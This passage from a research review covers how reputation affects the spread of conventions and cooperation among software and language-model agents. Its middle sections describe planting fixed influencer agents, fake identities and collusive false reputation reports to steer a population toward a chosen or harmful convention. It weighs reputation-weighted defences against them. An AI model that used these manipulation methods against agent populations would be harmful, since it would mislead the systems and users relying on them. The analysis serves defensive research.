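*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets how often a Q-learner tries a random action by comparing its reputation with its neighbours' average. Agents with worse reputations experiment more. At the strongest setting, with a normal rate of 10 per cent, an agent whose reputation is half the scale below the average experiments about 29 per cent of the time, and one equally far above it about 3 per cent. Disreputable agents can therefore discover cooperation by chance and rebuild their reputations, while reputable ones rarely damage theirs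 by accident. The method increased cooperation, especially when a defection also hurt a good reputation more than a bad one.

| Model | What reputation changes | Do agents copy others? |
|---|---|---|
| **He and colleagues** | Which neighbour an agent considers copying, and how much its groups earn | Yes, with a preference for reputable models |
| **Feng and colleagues** | How attractive a randomly chosen neighbour's results look | Yes |
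| **Zhao and colleagues** | How much an agent values its neighbours' payoffs | No |
| **Li and colleagues** | How often an agent experiments | No |

The model by He and colleagues is the only one that tests reputation-weighted adoption as Franks proposed it. Feng and colleagues' model is similar in that reputation affects whether an agent copies a neighbour, but their main comparison is between imitation with and without random changes, so it doesn't measure what reputation adds.

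### Prestige and the spread of cooperation

The idea that people prefer to learn from those with high standing has a longer history in anthropology. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) argued that natural selection favoured people who could identify the most successful members of their group and copy them. Learners also defer to these members so that they can stay close and learn more. Newcomers can use this deference as a clue to who is worth learning from.

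Prestige in this theory comes from skill or knowledge, whereas reputation in the models above comes from cooperating. The difference matters because learners often cannot tell which habits made someone successful. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) describes a novice who watches the best hunter in the community leave early, eat carrots, say a prayer and add a third feather to the arrows. Any of these might help, so the novice copies most of them. In Fijian villages, people were about seven times as likely to want to learn about yams from someone they considered the best yam grower, and two to three times as likely to want to learn about fishing from that person.

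An experiment that Henrich and colleagues describe found a similar effect on cooperation. Some players received gold stars and applause, supposedly for doing well in a trivia contest but in fact at random. They then played prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first. The second player copied the first mover 45 per cent of the time if the first mover had a star and 30 per cent of the time otherwise. The star made a player's choice more influential even though it gave no information about the game.

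*The Big Man Mechanism* models how copying the strategies of reputable neighbours could spread cooperation. Its name comes from the "Big Men" of Melanesia, informal leaders who depend on attracting followers.

1. Followers join groups at random, and each group has one leader.
2. The leader cooperates or defects, as it learned to do in childhood, while the followers watch.
3. Each follower copies the leader with probability *p* and otherwise does what it learned in childhood.
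4. Everyone receives a payoff from a public goods game, and the next generation is more likely to copy people with high payoffs.

In a large group, cooperation spreads if *p*²*b* is greater than *c*, where *c* is what a cooperator gives up and *b* is the total benefit to the group. The term *p*² is the probability that two followers have both copied the leader. If *b* is five times *c*, followers must copy their leader at least 45 per cent of the time.

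The leaders need not be more cooperative than anyone else, since followers copy defecting leaders just as readily. Copying supports cooperation by making members of a group resemble one another while groups still differ, so the benefits of cooperation go mostly to other cooperators. Murase and Hilbe's result on assessment rules also depended on uniformity within groups and differences between them.

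Followers must also retain the behaviour they copy. If they do so with probability *s*, the condition becomes *sp*²*b* > *c*. In the same example, followers that retain the behaviour half the time must copy their leader at least 63 per cent of the time. Cooperation cannot spread in large groups if followers never retain it. Followers that obey a leader only in the moment, out of fear or politeness, therefore do little to spread cooperation.

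Henrich and colleagues also asked whether evolution would favour people who copy less. Once cooperation is common, such people do as well as others, because nearly everyone has already learned to cooperate. Copying could therefore decline by chance, as careful judging does in Xu and colleagues' model. Henrich and colleagues expect copying to persist because it also helps people learn other skills, but a software agent built for one task might not have that reason to keep copying.

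The model excludes reputation by design, so its results show what copying can achieve without it. They support the idea that following a few prominent agents can spread cooperation, but they do not show whether agents should choose whom to copy based on past reliability.

### Role models for a norm

In *Role Model Based Mechanism for Norm Emergence in Artificial Agent Societies*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2008) let agents choose advisers based on their success. The agents play the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 dollars and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Offers initially range from 1 to 100 dollars, but every agent accepts only offers between 45 and 55.

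After each round of games, an agent looks for the neighbour whose offers have succeeded most often and asks it to be a role model. A neighbour that agrees sends the range of offers it makes, and the agent may then move its own range closer. Some agents refuse to advise or ignore advice, depending on a fixed trait called autonomy. In a random network of 200 agents with ten neighbours each on average, all agents had converged by the sixth round. When every agent was connected to every other, they converged by the third. Well-connected populations converged faster because agents could find a successful role model sooner.

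In the terms used here, the resulting pattern of offers is closer to a convention than a norm, because agents do not punish unusual offers beyond refusing them. The designers fixed the range of acceptable offers, so the convention is not arbitrary, and an agent that succeeds more often has found a better offer. If agents could also change what they accept, offering and accepting 30 dollars would work as reliably as offering and accepting 50, and a high success rate would reflect only which split the neighbours currently accept.

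Savarimuthu and colleagues assume that connected agents can see one another's results. In an open system, an agent might have to rely on reports instead, which reputation could supply. In future work, Savarimuthu and colleagues plan to give some advisers more weight, which would bring their method closer to Franks's proposal.

### Copying words from speakers with high standing

*Consequence of reputation in an open-ended Naming Game* (Brigatti, 2008) comes closer to testing reputation with an arbitrary convention. In a naming game, agents try to agree on a word for an object, and any word will do if everyone uses it. In the standard version, a speaker says a word to a randomly chosen hearer. If the hearer knows the word, both forget all their other words for the object. If not, the hearer learns it.

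After a failure in Brigatti's model, the hearer learns the word if the speaker has the higher reputation. If the hearer has the higher reputation, it learns nothing and the speaker invents a new word. A speaker's reputation rises by one after each success and falls by one after each failure.

Populations still agreed on one word. In populations of fewer than about 10,000 agents, the time to agreement grew as the population size to the power of 1.2, compared with 1.5 in the standard game. A population ten times larger took about 16 times as long to agree, rather than about 32 times. Reputation sped up the final stage, when agents drop rival words, but not the earlier stage, when they accumulate them. In larger populations the earlier stage takes up most of the time, so the advantage disappeared.

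This comparison doesn't isolate reputation, because Brigatti's agents can also invent new words throughout the game. A comparison within the model is more informative. Reputations started at random, and Brigatti varied how far apart they were:

- With equal starting reputations, agents had to remember the most words before they could agree.
- As the spread rose to a standard deviation of 5, they needed less memory, but the time to agreement changed little.
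- With a wider spread, agreement took much longer. Several highly reputable agents each built up a group that used a different word, and none would learn from the others.

Agents also needed less memory when only a small minority started with high reputations. Reputation therefore helps a population settle on a convention when agents defer to the same few others, but it can prolong disagreement when there are rival authorities.

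Brigatti's study tests reputation and conventions together, and is directly relevant to whether agents can use reputation to choose a convention. But its reputation score measures how successfully an agent communicates, not how reliable it is towards others. Agents gain nothing by cheating in a naming game, so a speaker loses reputation only when a hearer doesn't know its word.

An earlier simulation gives high-standing agents even more influence. In Azhar, Wan Abdullah and Ruzlan's *Dynamic Phase Structures in the Evolution of Conventions* (2005), each agent chooses one of two conventions to advocate and one to practise, and the two may differ. What others advocate affects both choices, an influence the paper calls "guru effects", while what others practise affects only the choice of which convention to practise. Agents then adjust how strongly they influence one another according to the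 payoffs.

The payoff for practising a convention is its advocates' share of all standing, and an agent's payoffs add to its own standing. If advocates of convention A have 60 per cent of the standing, agents that practise A earn 0.6 and those that practise B earn 0.4. The population often settled on practising one convention while some agents still advocated the other. With some settings, it switched back and forth between the two. Agents that practise A while advocating B may contribute to these reversals, because the standing they gain from A raises the payoff for practising B.

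Agents in this model do well by following prominent advocates because the designers defined a convention's value by its advocates' standing. Azhar and colleagues show a few example runs but report no averages and no comparison with runs in which standing has no effect. The simulation therefore gives little evidence about whether reputation helps agents choose well.

### What a good reputation reveals about a convention

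In the dilemma studied by He and colleagues, an agent earns a good reputation partly by cooperating, so an agent that prefers to copy reputable neighbours will usually be considering cooperation. But a reputation for reliability does not depend on whether an agent keeps left or right, so other agents cannot use it to tell which side is better.

A reputation for successful coordination is more useful, because when agents meet at random, those that follow the more common convention clash less often. Agents that copy the neighbours with the best records will therefore tend towards that convention. This copying could also entrench an inferior convention that happened to become common first.

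A reputation may help agents agree on a convention even when it carries no information about that convention. If everyone copies the same reputable agent, they all adopt the same convention. The agent's standing is then a source of salience in Lewis's sense, much like the gold stars in the prisoner's dilemma experiment. This requires agents to agree about who is reputable. If reputations are private, agents might copy different neighbours and remain divided, like the groups in Brigatti's populations.

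Following a few agents also makes the outcome depend more on chance. Suppose 60 per cent of a large population uses convention A and the rest use B, an agent's reputation is unrelated to the convention it uses, and everyone adopts whatever most of the 11 most reputable agents use. The whole population would then switch to B about 25 per cent of the time. This does little lasting harm if the conventions are equally good, but the population could abandon a better convention that most agents had found.

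Strong deference can also make it harder to discover better strategies. In *Emergence of innovations in networked populations with reputation-driven interactions*, Gallarta-Sáenz, Pérez-Martínez and Gómez-Gardeñes (2024) simulated agents that combine their knowledge in pairs to invent new technologies. The most advanced invention required discoveries from two separate lines of development. A weak or moderate preference for knowledgeable partners led to faster progress than random pairing, but a strong preference concentrated knowledge in a few agents and reduced the variety of discoveries. Their model does not include conventions, but a population that copies only its most reputable members could likewise stop trying alternatives. Such copying would also give considerable influence to any planted agents that earned a good reputation.

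## Small groups that steer a convention, and whether reputation could stop them

Because conventions spread by precedent, a few planted agents that never change their behavior can determine which convention the others adopt, even where no agent keeps track of reputations.

### How influencer agents set a precedent

Suppose an agent plays the coordination game with ten neighbours and has ten conventions to choose from. With the same payoffs as before, 4 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, following a convention that a share *p* of its neighbours follow earns 5*p* − 1 per encounter on average. If every neighbour follows a different convention, each earns −0.5, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. If an agent that always plays A then replaces the neighbour that played B, two neighbours play A. Playing A now earns 0, more than any other convention, so the agent does best to play A too. Its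 neighbours then see one more agent playing A, and the convention can spread from there.

By the same arithmetic, a convention that is already common is hard to displace. If eight of the ten neighbours play B, then B is worth 3, while A is worth only −0.5 even with one planted neighbour playing it.

An influencer agent follows one fixed convention so that others adopt it. It has no special powers, and whoever adds it does not have to change how the other agents work, so the method suits open systems. Franks, Griffiths and Jhumka (2012), in *Manipulating convention emergence using influencer agents*, tested it on 1,000 agents that had to agree on a vocabulary. Each agent started by assigning one of ten words at random to each of ten concepts, which allows ten billion vocabularies. The best vocabularies give every concept its own word. Agents occasionally sent part of their vocabulary to their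 neighbours with a quality score, and occasionally replaced part of their own with the best-scoring part they had received. The influencers all shared one of the best vocabularies and ignored everything they received.

The table shows how often the most common vocabulary ended up within two words of the influencers' version on a scale-free network.

| Influencers | Where they sit | Runs won |
|---|---|---|
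| 5 | Least-connected agents | 20% |
| 5 | Random | 46% |
| 5 | Best-connected agents | 66% |
| 10 | Best-connected agents | 100% |

With five randomly placed influencers, the most common vocabulary exactly matched theirs in 43 per cent of runs. Winning every run took 100 influencers when they were placed at random, but ten when they were placed on the best-connected agents. A win means only that no other vocabulary had more users. On a small-world network, ten well-placed influencers also won every run, but in the sample run the paper describes, the largest group sharing a vocabulary had 115 of the 1,000 agents.

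### Before and after conventions settle

In chapter 7 of the thesis, Franks asks what influencers can do once a convention exists. The model uses samples of 1,000 agents from three real networks: scientific co-authors, members of the file-sharing system Gnutella, and email users at a European institution. At each step, every agent plays the ten-choice coordination game with a random neighbour. About half the time, it bases its choice on what has worked well for it, and otherwise on what it has seen others do. One choice in ten is random.

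A convention's followers are the agents that have used it in at least 90 per cent of their last 20 interactions. Without influencers, several conventions coexist. Their follower counts level off after 1,000 to 1,200 steps, and the largest convention has at most about 350 followers.

The table gives the average number of followers a chosen convention gained. Franks also tried one-off payments, which reward agents as if they had already done well by playing the convention. The largest payment, 100 units, is 25 times what an agent can earn in one interaction.

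| Method | From the start | From step 500 | From step 500, replacing one agent per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten influencers, best-connected** | 80 | 13 | 129 |
| **Ten influencers, random** | 65 | 12 | 14 |
| **100 units to each of the 100 best-connected agents** | 206 | 11 | 43 |

Franks found no statistically significant difference between starting the small group at step 500 and starting it at step 1,000 or 1,500. Precedent had therefore removed most of the group's chance to influence the convention well before conventions stopped growing.

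Replacing one agent per step made the settled convention open to change again. At that rate, a population of 1,000 goes through 3,500 replacements between step 500 and the end of the run at step 4,000. If the program picks agents at random, only about 3 per cent of those present at step 500 remain at the end. The influencers probably gained most of their 129 followers among newcomers, which had no habits to give up, rather than by converting settled agents.

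Influencers that doubled a partner's payoff for matching them added 102 followers from the start instead of 80. Those that multiplied a partner's loss by ten after a mismatch added only 51. Franks suggests that a penalty discourages an agent from making one choice but gives it no information about which of the other nine to make.

The follower counts are only rough. When influencers were present from the start, one in the best-connected position added about 132 followers, ten added 80, and fifty added 321. Franks does not explain why ten gained fewer than one. The convention's rank among the ten conventions follows a more sensible order, rising by 2.1 places with one influencer and by 4.6 with either ten or fifty.

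Position also matters for a lone influencer. In chapter 6, when one influencer was placed at random, its convention won about 10 per cent of runs, as expected by chance with ten conventions. When the influencer was placed on the best-connected agent, its convention won 38 to 45 per cent of runs in the co-author and Enron email networks, but only 12 to 28 per cent in Gnutella, where agents have fewer links. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports the same advantage for well-connected positions in simulations based on language models.

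An established convention can be vulnerable even in a population without newcomers. In *Destabilising Conventions using Temporary Interventions*, Marchant, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) turned well-connected followers of the leading convention into agents that always played the second most common one. Fifty such agents among 1,000 on a random network reduced the leading convention's following but did not overturn it. However, they also report that a small share of such agents can replace an established convention if they are in the right places for long enough.

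### Planting a bad convention

Influencers can also do harm. Franks and colleagues repeated the vocabulary experiment with influencers whose vocabularies were random and therefore poor, averaging 0.52 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. When 50 influencers shared one poor vocabulary, the largest group ended with 445 agents in a run the paper classes as bad, 566 in an average run and 640 in a good one, compared with 735 in a sample run without influencers. The damage was smaller when each influencer had a different poor vocabulary.

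In this experiment the influencers obstructed agreement, but the paper does not show the population adopting their vocabulary. Ordinary agents took the best-scoring material available, which gave them a reason to reject the influencers' vocabulary. They would have no such reason in the thesis's coordination game, where all ten conventions are equally good for the players. Franks gives the example of a company that wants its brand to become the conventional choice. A convention of sending every request through one company's servers might work well for both parties to each exchange and still let that company see all the traffic.

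All of these experiments test conventions without reputation. They matter here because they show what a reputation system would have to prevent.

### Weighting precedent by reputation

Franks suggested reputation-weighted adoption as a defence against undesirable conventions, but did not specify a procedure. One simple version would work like this:

1. The agent keeps a list of recent interactions it has seen and the convention that each player used.
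2. It looks up each player's reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. For each convention, it adds up the reputations of the players, counting a player again each time it appears.
4. It adopts the convention with the highest total, and keeps its current one if there is a tie.

If every agent had a reputation of 1, the totals would be simple counts and the agent would be following ordinary precedent.

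Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent has seen six plays of A by influencers with a reputation of 0.2, and four plays of B by agents with a reputation of 0.9. A wins six to four if the agent counts every play equally. If it weights each play by reputation, A scores 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 and B scores 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so B wins. A would win the weighted count only if the influencers' reputation passed 0.6, because 6 × 0.6 = 3.6.

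More generally, if players of A have reputation *r*ᴬ and players of B have *r*ᴮ, A wins when its share of the plays exceeds

*r*ᴮ / (*r*ᴬ + *r*ᴮ).

When agents weight plays by reputation, influencers with a reputation of 0.2 among agents with 0.9 need about 82 per cent of the plays that an agent sees to sway it, instead of just over half. Well-connected influencers have an advantage because they appear in more interactions. Counting each player only once would limit that advantage.

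An agent that meets partners at random still loses if it alone follows a reputable minority. It benefits only if enough others also follow the minority to keep B common.

### Influencers with a good name

An influencer can earn a good reputation without cheating anyone, by delivering intact files, paying its debts and passing on messages, and then use that reputation to promote its convention. Reputation was a better guide in the dilemma games of the last section, because agents earned it through the behaviour that others were deciding whether to copy.

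If the influencers reach 0.9, the same as everyone else, the weights cancel out and the defence has no effect. If they reach 0.9 while ordinary agents average 0.6, they need only 40 per cent of the plays, so the rule helps them. Brigatti's naming game has a similar weakness, because the words that survive generally come from the agents with the highest reputations.

The obvious remedy is to keep a separate reputation for conventions, like the one that Grizard and colleagues designed but did not test, so that agents gain no influence over conventions by providing good files. Agents would still have to decide what this reputation should measure, which could be how often an agent's partners coordinate with it successfully. If 30 per cent of agents play A and the rest play B, players of A have a reputation of about 0.3 and players of B about 0.7. An agent that happens to see six plays of A and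 four of B, and weights each play by the player's reputation, gets totals of 1.8 for A and 2.8 for B, so it stays with B. The measure therefore protects an agent whose neighbourhood is full of influencers, but it would not help once the influencers had converted half of the population.

### Fresh identities and newcomers

An influencer with a bad reputation can leave and return under a new identity. How much this helps depends on the reputation given to new identities. The four plays of B in the illustration have a total weight of 3.6. To outweigh them, influencers need eight plays by new identities that start at 0.5, or 37 by new identities that start at 0.1. If new identities start at 0, no number of plays is enough.

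Giving newcomers a low starting reputation is therefore the natural response, but it also affects honest newcomers. They have no influence when others choose a convention, even if they bring a better one from elsewhere. Distrust can also reduce cooperation. Song and colleagues' agents cooperated less when they all started with the lowest opinion of one another instead of a neutral one, though this is only indirect evidence about a few newcomers joining an established population.

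Newcomers also have to choose a convention before they know anybody's reputation. If they give every stranger the same weight, they are only counting plays, as they would without reputation. In Franks's simulations, the influencers did best when newcomers kept arriving, so the defence would be weakest when influencers are most effective.

Newcomers could ask others for reputations, but the answers may not concern the agents they meet. *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (2014) let agents use reputation to choose partners for a bargaining game. Even with 50 agents, only about a quarter of the reputation information an agent received was about one of its neighbours. In populations of 10 to 10,000, the results with and without reputation did not differ significantly, because agents almost always had to fall back on default values. The paper suggests passing reports along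 the same links that agents use to interact. A public registry would also solve the problem, but it would require some central control.

### False reports

Influencers can also praise one another. Suppose all ten players in the illustration rate everyone, themselves included. The six influencers give themselves and one another 0.95, while the four other players give them 0.2. A plain average gives each influencer a reputation of 0.65, just above the 0.6 they need.

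One defence is to give more weight to reports from reputable agents. With the original reputations of 0.2 and 0.9 as weights, each influencer's reputation is about 0.39, and B still wins. The influencers can respond by also rating the others at 0.2. B then leads by 2.9 to 2.3 after one round of reports, but A leads by 3.2 to 2.4 if agents use the new reputations to weight a second round.

If three influencers tell the same lies and seven honest agents tell the same truths, B keeps about 86 per cent of the total weight no matter how many rounds follow. Weighting reports therefore works while liars are a small minority of those an agent hears from. It is harder to keep liars in the minority when identities are easy to create, because one influencer can submit many reports.

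The evidence from simulations concerns reputations for honesty, not conventions. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), agents talk about one another and sometimes lie. Uncritical agents, which accept what they hear, are very vulnerable to exaggerated lies. Other agents judge whether a statement is credible before they learn from it.

Franks and colleagues' vocabulary experiment was similarly vulnerable to lying. Agents sent their own quality scores, and Franks and colleagues assumed that these were honest but acknowledged that malicious agents could send false ones. An influencer with a poor vocabulary could then claim a perfect score, and the other agents would lose their reason to reject the vocabulary.

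### When conformity earns the reputation

A reputation system can also make a bad convention hard to replace. When observers treat any departure from the established convention as a sign of unreliability, its followers gain reputation and dissenters lose it. If followers have a reputation of 0.9 and dissenters 0.2, a new convention again needs 82 per cent of the plays before an agent adopts it. That threshold stops reformers as well as malicious influencers, whether the established convention is good or bad.

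Populations sometimes need reformers because, as Franks points out, an inferior convention may have become dominant or a change in the environment may call for a different one. In *Engineering the emergence of norms*, Haynes, Luck and colleagues stress that a norm can spread without being beneficial. They name loss of reputation as a common punishment for breaking etiquette, and describe how army officers continued to duel illegally because they felt obliged to defend their honour.

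Lock-in can also occur without punishment by others. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), three simulated agents inferred their group's norms from what they observed and gave up some reward if they broke a norm they believed in. They settled on a shared set of norms without anyone enforcing it. According to the paper, these internal costs help stabilise inefficient or even harmful norms. Losing reputation for breaking a norm would add to these costs.

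The tendency may be stronger if agents gain reputation by persuading others. In *Consequence of reputation in the Sznajd consensus model* (2010), four neighbours that agree can convert any adjoining agent whose reputation is lower than the group's average. Each conversion raises the reputation of all four, which makes the next one easier. *The Sznajd model with limited persuasion* (2011) weakens this feedback by letting groups also lose reputation and by giving agents a fixed chance of keeping their opinion regardless of the group's reputation. Agents that sometimes ignore reputation could preserve an alternative convention, though they would also give influencers a chance to change the existing one.

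Grizard and colleagues' separation of rules from conventions addresses lock-in most directly. An agent that delivers sound files in an unusual format would keep its reputation for reliability, and other agents would still consider its example when choosing a convention. But an influencer could also benefit, because a reputation system that ignores conformity doesn't exclude any reliable agent for introducing a new convention. Rewarding conformity would exclude influencers along with every other agent that introduces one.

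### What researchers have tested

No published experiment appears to have tested this defence on conventions. A test would plant influencers in a population with reputations and compare how many followers they gain with and without agents weighting precedent by reputation.

In the vocabulary experiment, agents send a quality score that partly resembles a reputation. Half of the score is the agent's own recent success in being understood, although the agent reports this itself. In populations without influencers, agents that picked the best-scoring material came to understand about 90 per cent of messages, compared with about 30 per cent for agents that picked at random. This suggests that agents can use one another's records to settle on a convention. But the other half of the score measures the vocabulary, and Franks and colleagues did not test the two halves separately. They also used only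 agents that picked by score in the experiments with influencers, so the results do not show whether the score made influencers stronger or weaker.

In *Naming Game on Adaptive Weighted Networks* (2011), Brigatti tested reputation with a convention, but without influencers. Agents talk more often to partners they have communicated with successfully. This mechanism is closer to trust than to reputation, and it affects whom an agent talks to rather than which words it adopts.

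Research on tipping points examines how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention, but it leaves out reputation. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates from 3.5 to 40 per cent of the population. The most recent studies vary factors other than reputation. Passaro and colleagues vary the network and the position of the minority. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) reviews a model in which a smaller minority can succeed if the beliefs it promotes fit together well.

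In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) let influencers move by swapping places with their neighbours. Ordinary agents adopt whatever they have seen most often around them, giving every agent equal weight. The paper explicitly leaves the authority of influencers out of its scope. In many of its settings, the influencers' convention always took over eventually, and the number and movement of influencers mainly affected how long this took. Reputation-weighted adoption might only delay such influencers. Agents would also have to pass on each influencer's reputation as it moved, so that its new neighbours could benefit from what its old ones had learned.

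## Populations of language models

Most of the agents described so far had only the knowledge their designers programmed into them. An agent that runs on a large language model has also learned from human writing what praise and blame mean and how people usually repay favours. Such agents may therefore share conventions and biases before they ever meet.

### Agreeing on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether language models can settle on a convention without a reputation system. A program paired 24 agents at random, and each agent picked one of ten letters as a name without seeing its partner's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents that pick at random match one time in ten and lose 35 points per interaction on average, while agents that all use one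 letter gain 100 every time.

Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions, with both players' choices and its own score. It was told to maximise its own points but not that it belonged to a population. The program shuffled the list of letters every time, so no letter could stand out by always coming first.

The agents in each population all ran on one model, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. Every population came to agree on a single letter. Populations running three of the four models did so within 15 rounds of play, while those running Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Agreement also emerged among 200 agents and when agents could choose from all 26 letters.

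Conventions form mainly because agents follow precedent. In a version with only two letters, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter after 99 per cent of matches and switched after 97 per cent of mismatches. A few agents match early by luck and keep their letters, and their later partners copy them.

### A bias that single agents do not show

With the whole alphabet available, populations always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. When A was not an option, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference among ten letters on their first move, but their populations still settled on some letters much more often than others.

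Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens with the letters Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 51 per cent of the time in their first interaction and 49 per cent in their second, no different from chance. In their third, they chose M 56 per cent of the time.

Most of the difference comes from agents that have failed twice. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M has just seen a partner use M, and switches to M 85 per cent of the time. An agent that played Q against M and then M against Q has just seen a partner use Q, but switches to Q only 45 per cent of the time. The 56 per cent is the average over the eight most likely histories, and these two account for about four fifths of the excess over 50 per cent. From then on, M appears in more successful interactions, which gives agents more and more precedent for using it.

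A designer who tested one agent at a time, with no history, would not find this bias. The bias also weakens the assumption that the choice between equally good conventions is arbitrary, since a population of language models may favour one of them for reasons that nobody chose.

### Overturning a settled name

Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one of the two letters and added committed agents, called influencer agents in this report, that always played the other letter. The population ended in a mixed state if the number of committed agents was below a threshold, and the whole population switched to their letter if it was above.

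The share needed ranged from 2 per cent in a Llama 3 population (one agent out of 48) to 67 per cent in a Llama 2 population (16 out of 24). Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people that supports a threshold of 25 per cent.

The range does not measure how resistant each model is to change, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five, which probably made them easier to sway. The threshold also depended heavily on which letter the population started with. Displacing the letter that the model favoured took many more committed agents, while Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter even without any.

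An influencer that knows a model's preferences could choose a convention the model already favors, which would spread with little effort. Weighting precedent by reputation would protect less against this, because reputable agents running on the same model would drift toward the same convention.

### Spreading a norm by conversation

Language models can also persuade one another to accept rules that carry an obligation. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) placed agents with conflicting preferences in Smallville, a simulated village. A few "norm entrepreneurs" began with personal norms, such as not smoking indoors, and started a conversation about a norm when they saw another agent break it.

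The listener extracted any rule from the conversation and rated its importance from 1 to 100. It then checked that the rule matched what the speaker had said, was new, did not conflict with norms the listener already held, and was correctly classified as either what agents ought to do or what most of them do. If the rule passed, the listener took it into account in its plans.

In every run, all the agents came to accept and follow some shared norms, and conflicts almost disappeared. One agent, a habitual smoker, gradually accepted the smoking ban and later reminded another agent of it. Rules about what agents ought to do spread more easily than descriptions of common practice.

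This is evidence about norms alone, because the agents kept no reputations. It also depends on a module that prompts every agent to consider its norms when it plans. An independently built agent without that module could keep smoking after other agents asked it to stop.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied agents that have a reason to cheat. Their main experiment was a donation game in which help lowered the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Nine agents played 36 encounters, enough for each pair to meet exactly once, so nobody could repay a favour directly. Their system, called ALIGN, works as follows:

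1. The donor reads a public log of messages and its own past experience, and decides whether to help.
2. The recipient sees the decision and posts a message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical.
3. The message joins the log, where every later partner can read it. Both agents also write a reflection to guide their future choices.

The prompts described each agent as self-interested, rational and far-sighted. They included no instructions to cooperate, track reputations or report honestly, and no fixed assessment rule determined which acts deserved praise.

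Zhu and colleagues first worked out when cooperation pays. Suppose an agent alternates between the two roles and gives each round *γ* times the weight of the round before. If everyone helps until someone refuses, and a refusal ends all future help, then helping is worth

−*c* + *γb* − *γ*²*c* + *γ*³*b* − … = (*γb* − *c*)/(1 − *γ*²),

while refusing is worth nothing. Helping therefore pays when *γ* exceeds *c*/*b*, which is 0.2 here. If there is no gossip, refusing is always better because future partners never learn of it. Refusing is also better if everyone knows when the game will end, since a good name has no value in the last round, and then none in the round before, and so on back to the first.

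Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, came close to these predictions. The table compares two of them with GPT-4o mini, a chat model that answers directly. All the agents could gossip.

| Condition | DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | o4-mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Endless game, *γ* = 0.1** | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| **Endless game, *γ* = 0.5** | 80% | 97% | 100% |
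| **Endless game, *γ* = 0.99** | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| **Known last round, *γ* = 0.99** | 0% | 2% | 96% |

(The "endless" games also stopped after 36 encounters, but the agents did not know that they would.)

GPT-4o mini cooperated almost all the time even when helping did not benefit it, so its high scores are weak evidence that reputation gave it a reason to help. The reasoning models are a better test because they cooperated only when a good reputation benefited them.

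### The same signal with and without an agreed meaning

In one set of experiments, Zhu and colleagues replaced written gossip with a single digit, 0 or 1, that the recipient could post about the donor. In one condition, the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. In another, they all knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. The table gives the share of encounters in which donors helped, with *γ* at 0.99. The bottom row is calculated from the eight models' results.

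| Model | No reports | Digits, no agreed meaning | Digits, agreed meaning | Written gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode** | 0% | 87% | 100% | 94% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 26% | 47% | 60% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 10% | 81% | 94% |
| **Kimi K2** | 0% | 3% | 56% | 73% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode** | 0% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
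| **Qwen3 235B** | 0% | 19% | 36% | 69% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 20% | 99% | 98% |
| **Average** | 5.5% | 43% | 77% | 86% |

Letting agents post a digit raised cooperation by about 38 percentage points on average, and agreeing on its meaning added another 34. The second gain is unusually direct evidence that a shared convention makes reputation work better, because both conditions have the reputation system and only the convention changes. Agreeing on what labels mean is also the problem that Anastassacos and colleagues' fixed agents solved for reinforcement learners.

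The effect varied widely between models. Agreement on the digits raised cooperation by 79 points for o4-mini and 71 for Llama 4 Maverick, but GPT-4o mini had almost no room to improve. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 are uncertain, because each condition had only five runs and results varied a lot from run to run.

An example from o4-mini shows why agreement on what signals mean matters. Without it, a donor refused to help because it could not count on others to understand a good signal. The recipient then posted a 0 to mark the refusal, as the convention would have required. Both agents may have had the same meaning in mind, but the donor had no reason to expect that everyone else did, and a convention in Lewis's sense depends on that expectation.

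Explaining that 1 means approval also reminds agents that others are judging them, which could account for some of the gain. A useful control would reverse the digits, so that 0 meant approval. If agents cooperated just as much, it would show that they could follow an agreed code without relying on the usual associations of 0 and 1.

The experiment also has no condition with a shared norm but no reports, in which agents would be told that group members ought to help one another but would have no way to post anything. The results therefore cannot show how much a norm would achieve by itself, or whether a norm and gossip together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects.

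Written gossip raised average cooperation by a further 9 points compared with digits that had an agreed meaning. Gossip already relies on a convention, since ordinary words of praise and criticism have a shared meaning for all the agents. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cooperation may depend on assumptions about reputation and punishment that the models learned in training.

### Lies and a choice of partner

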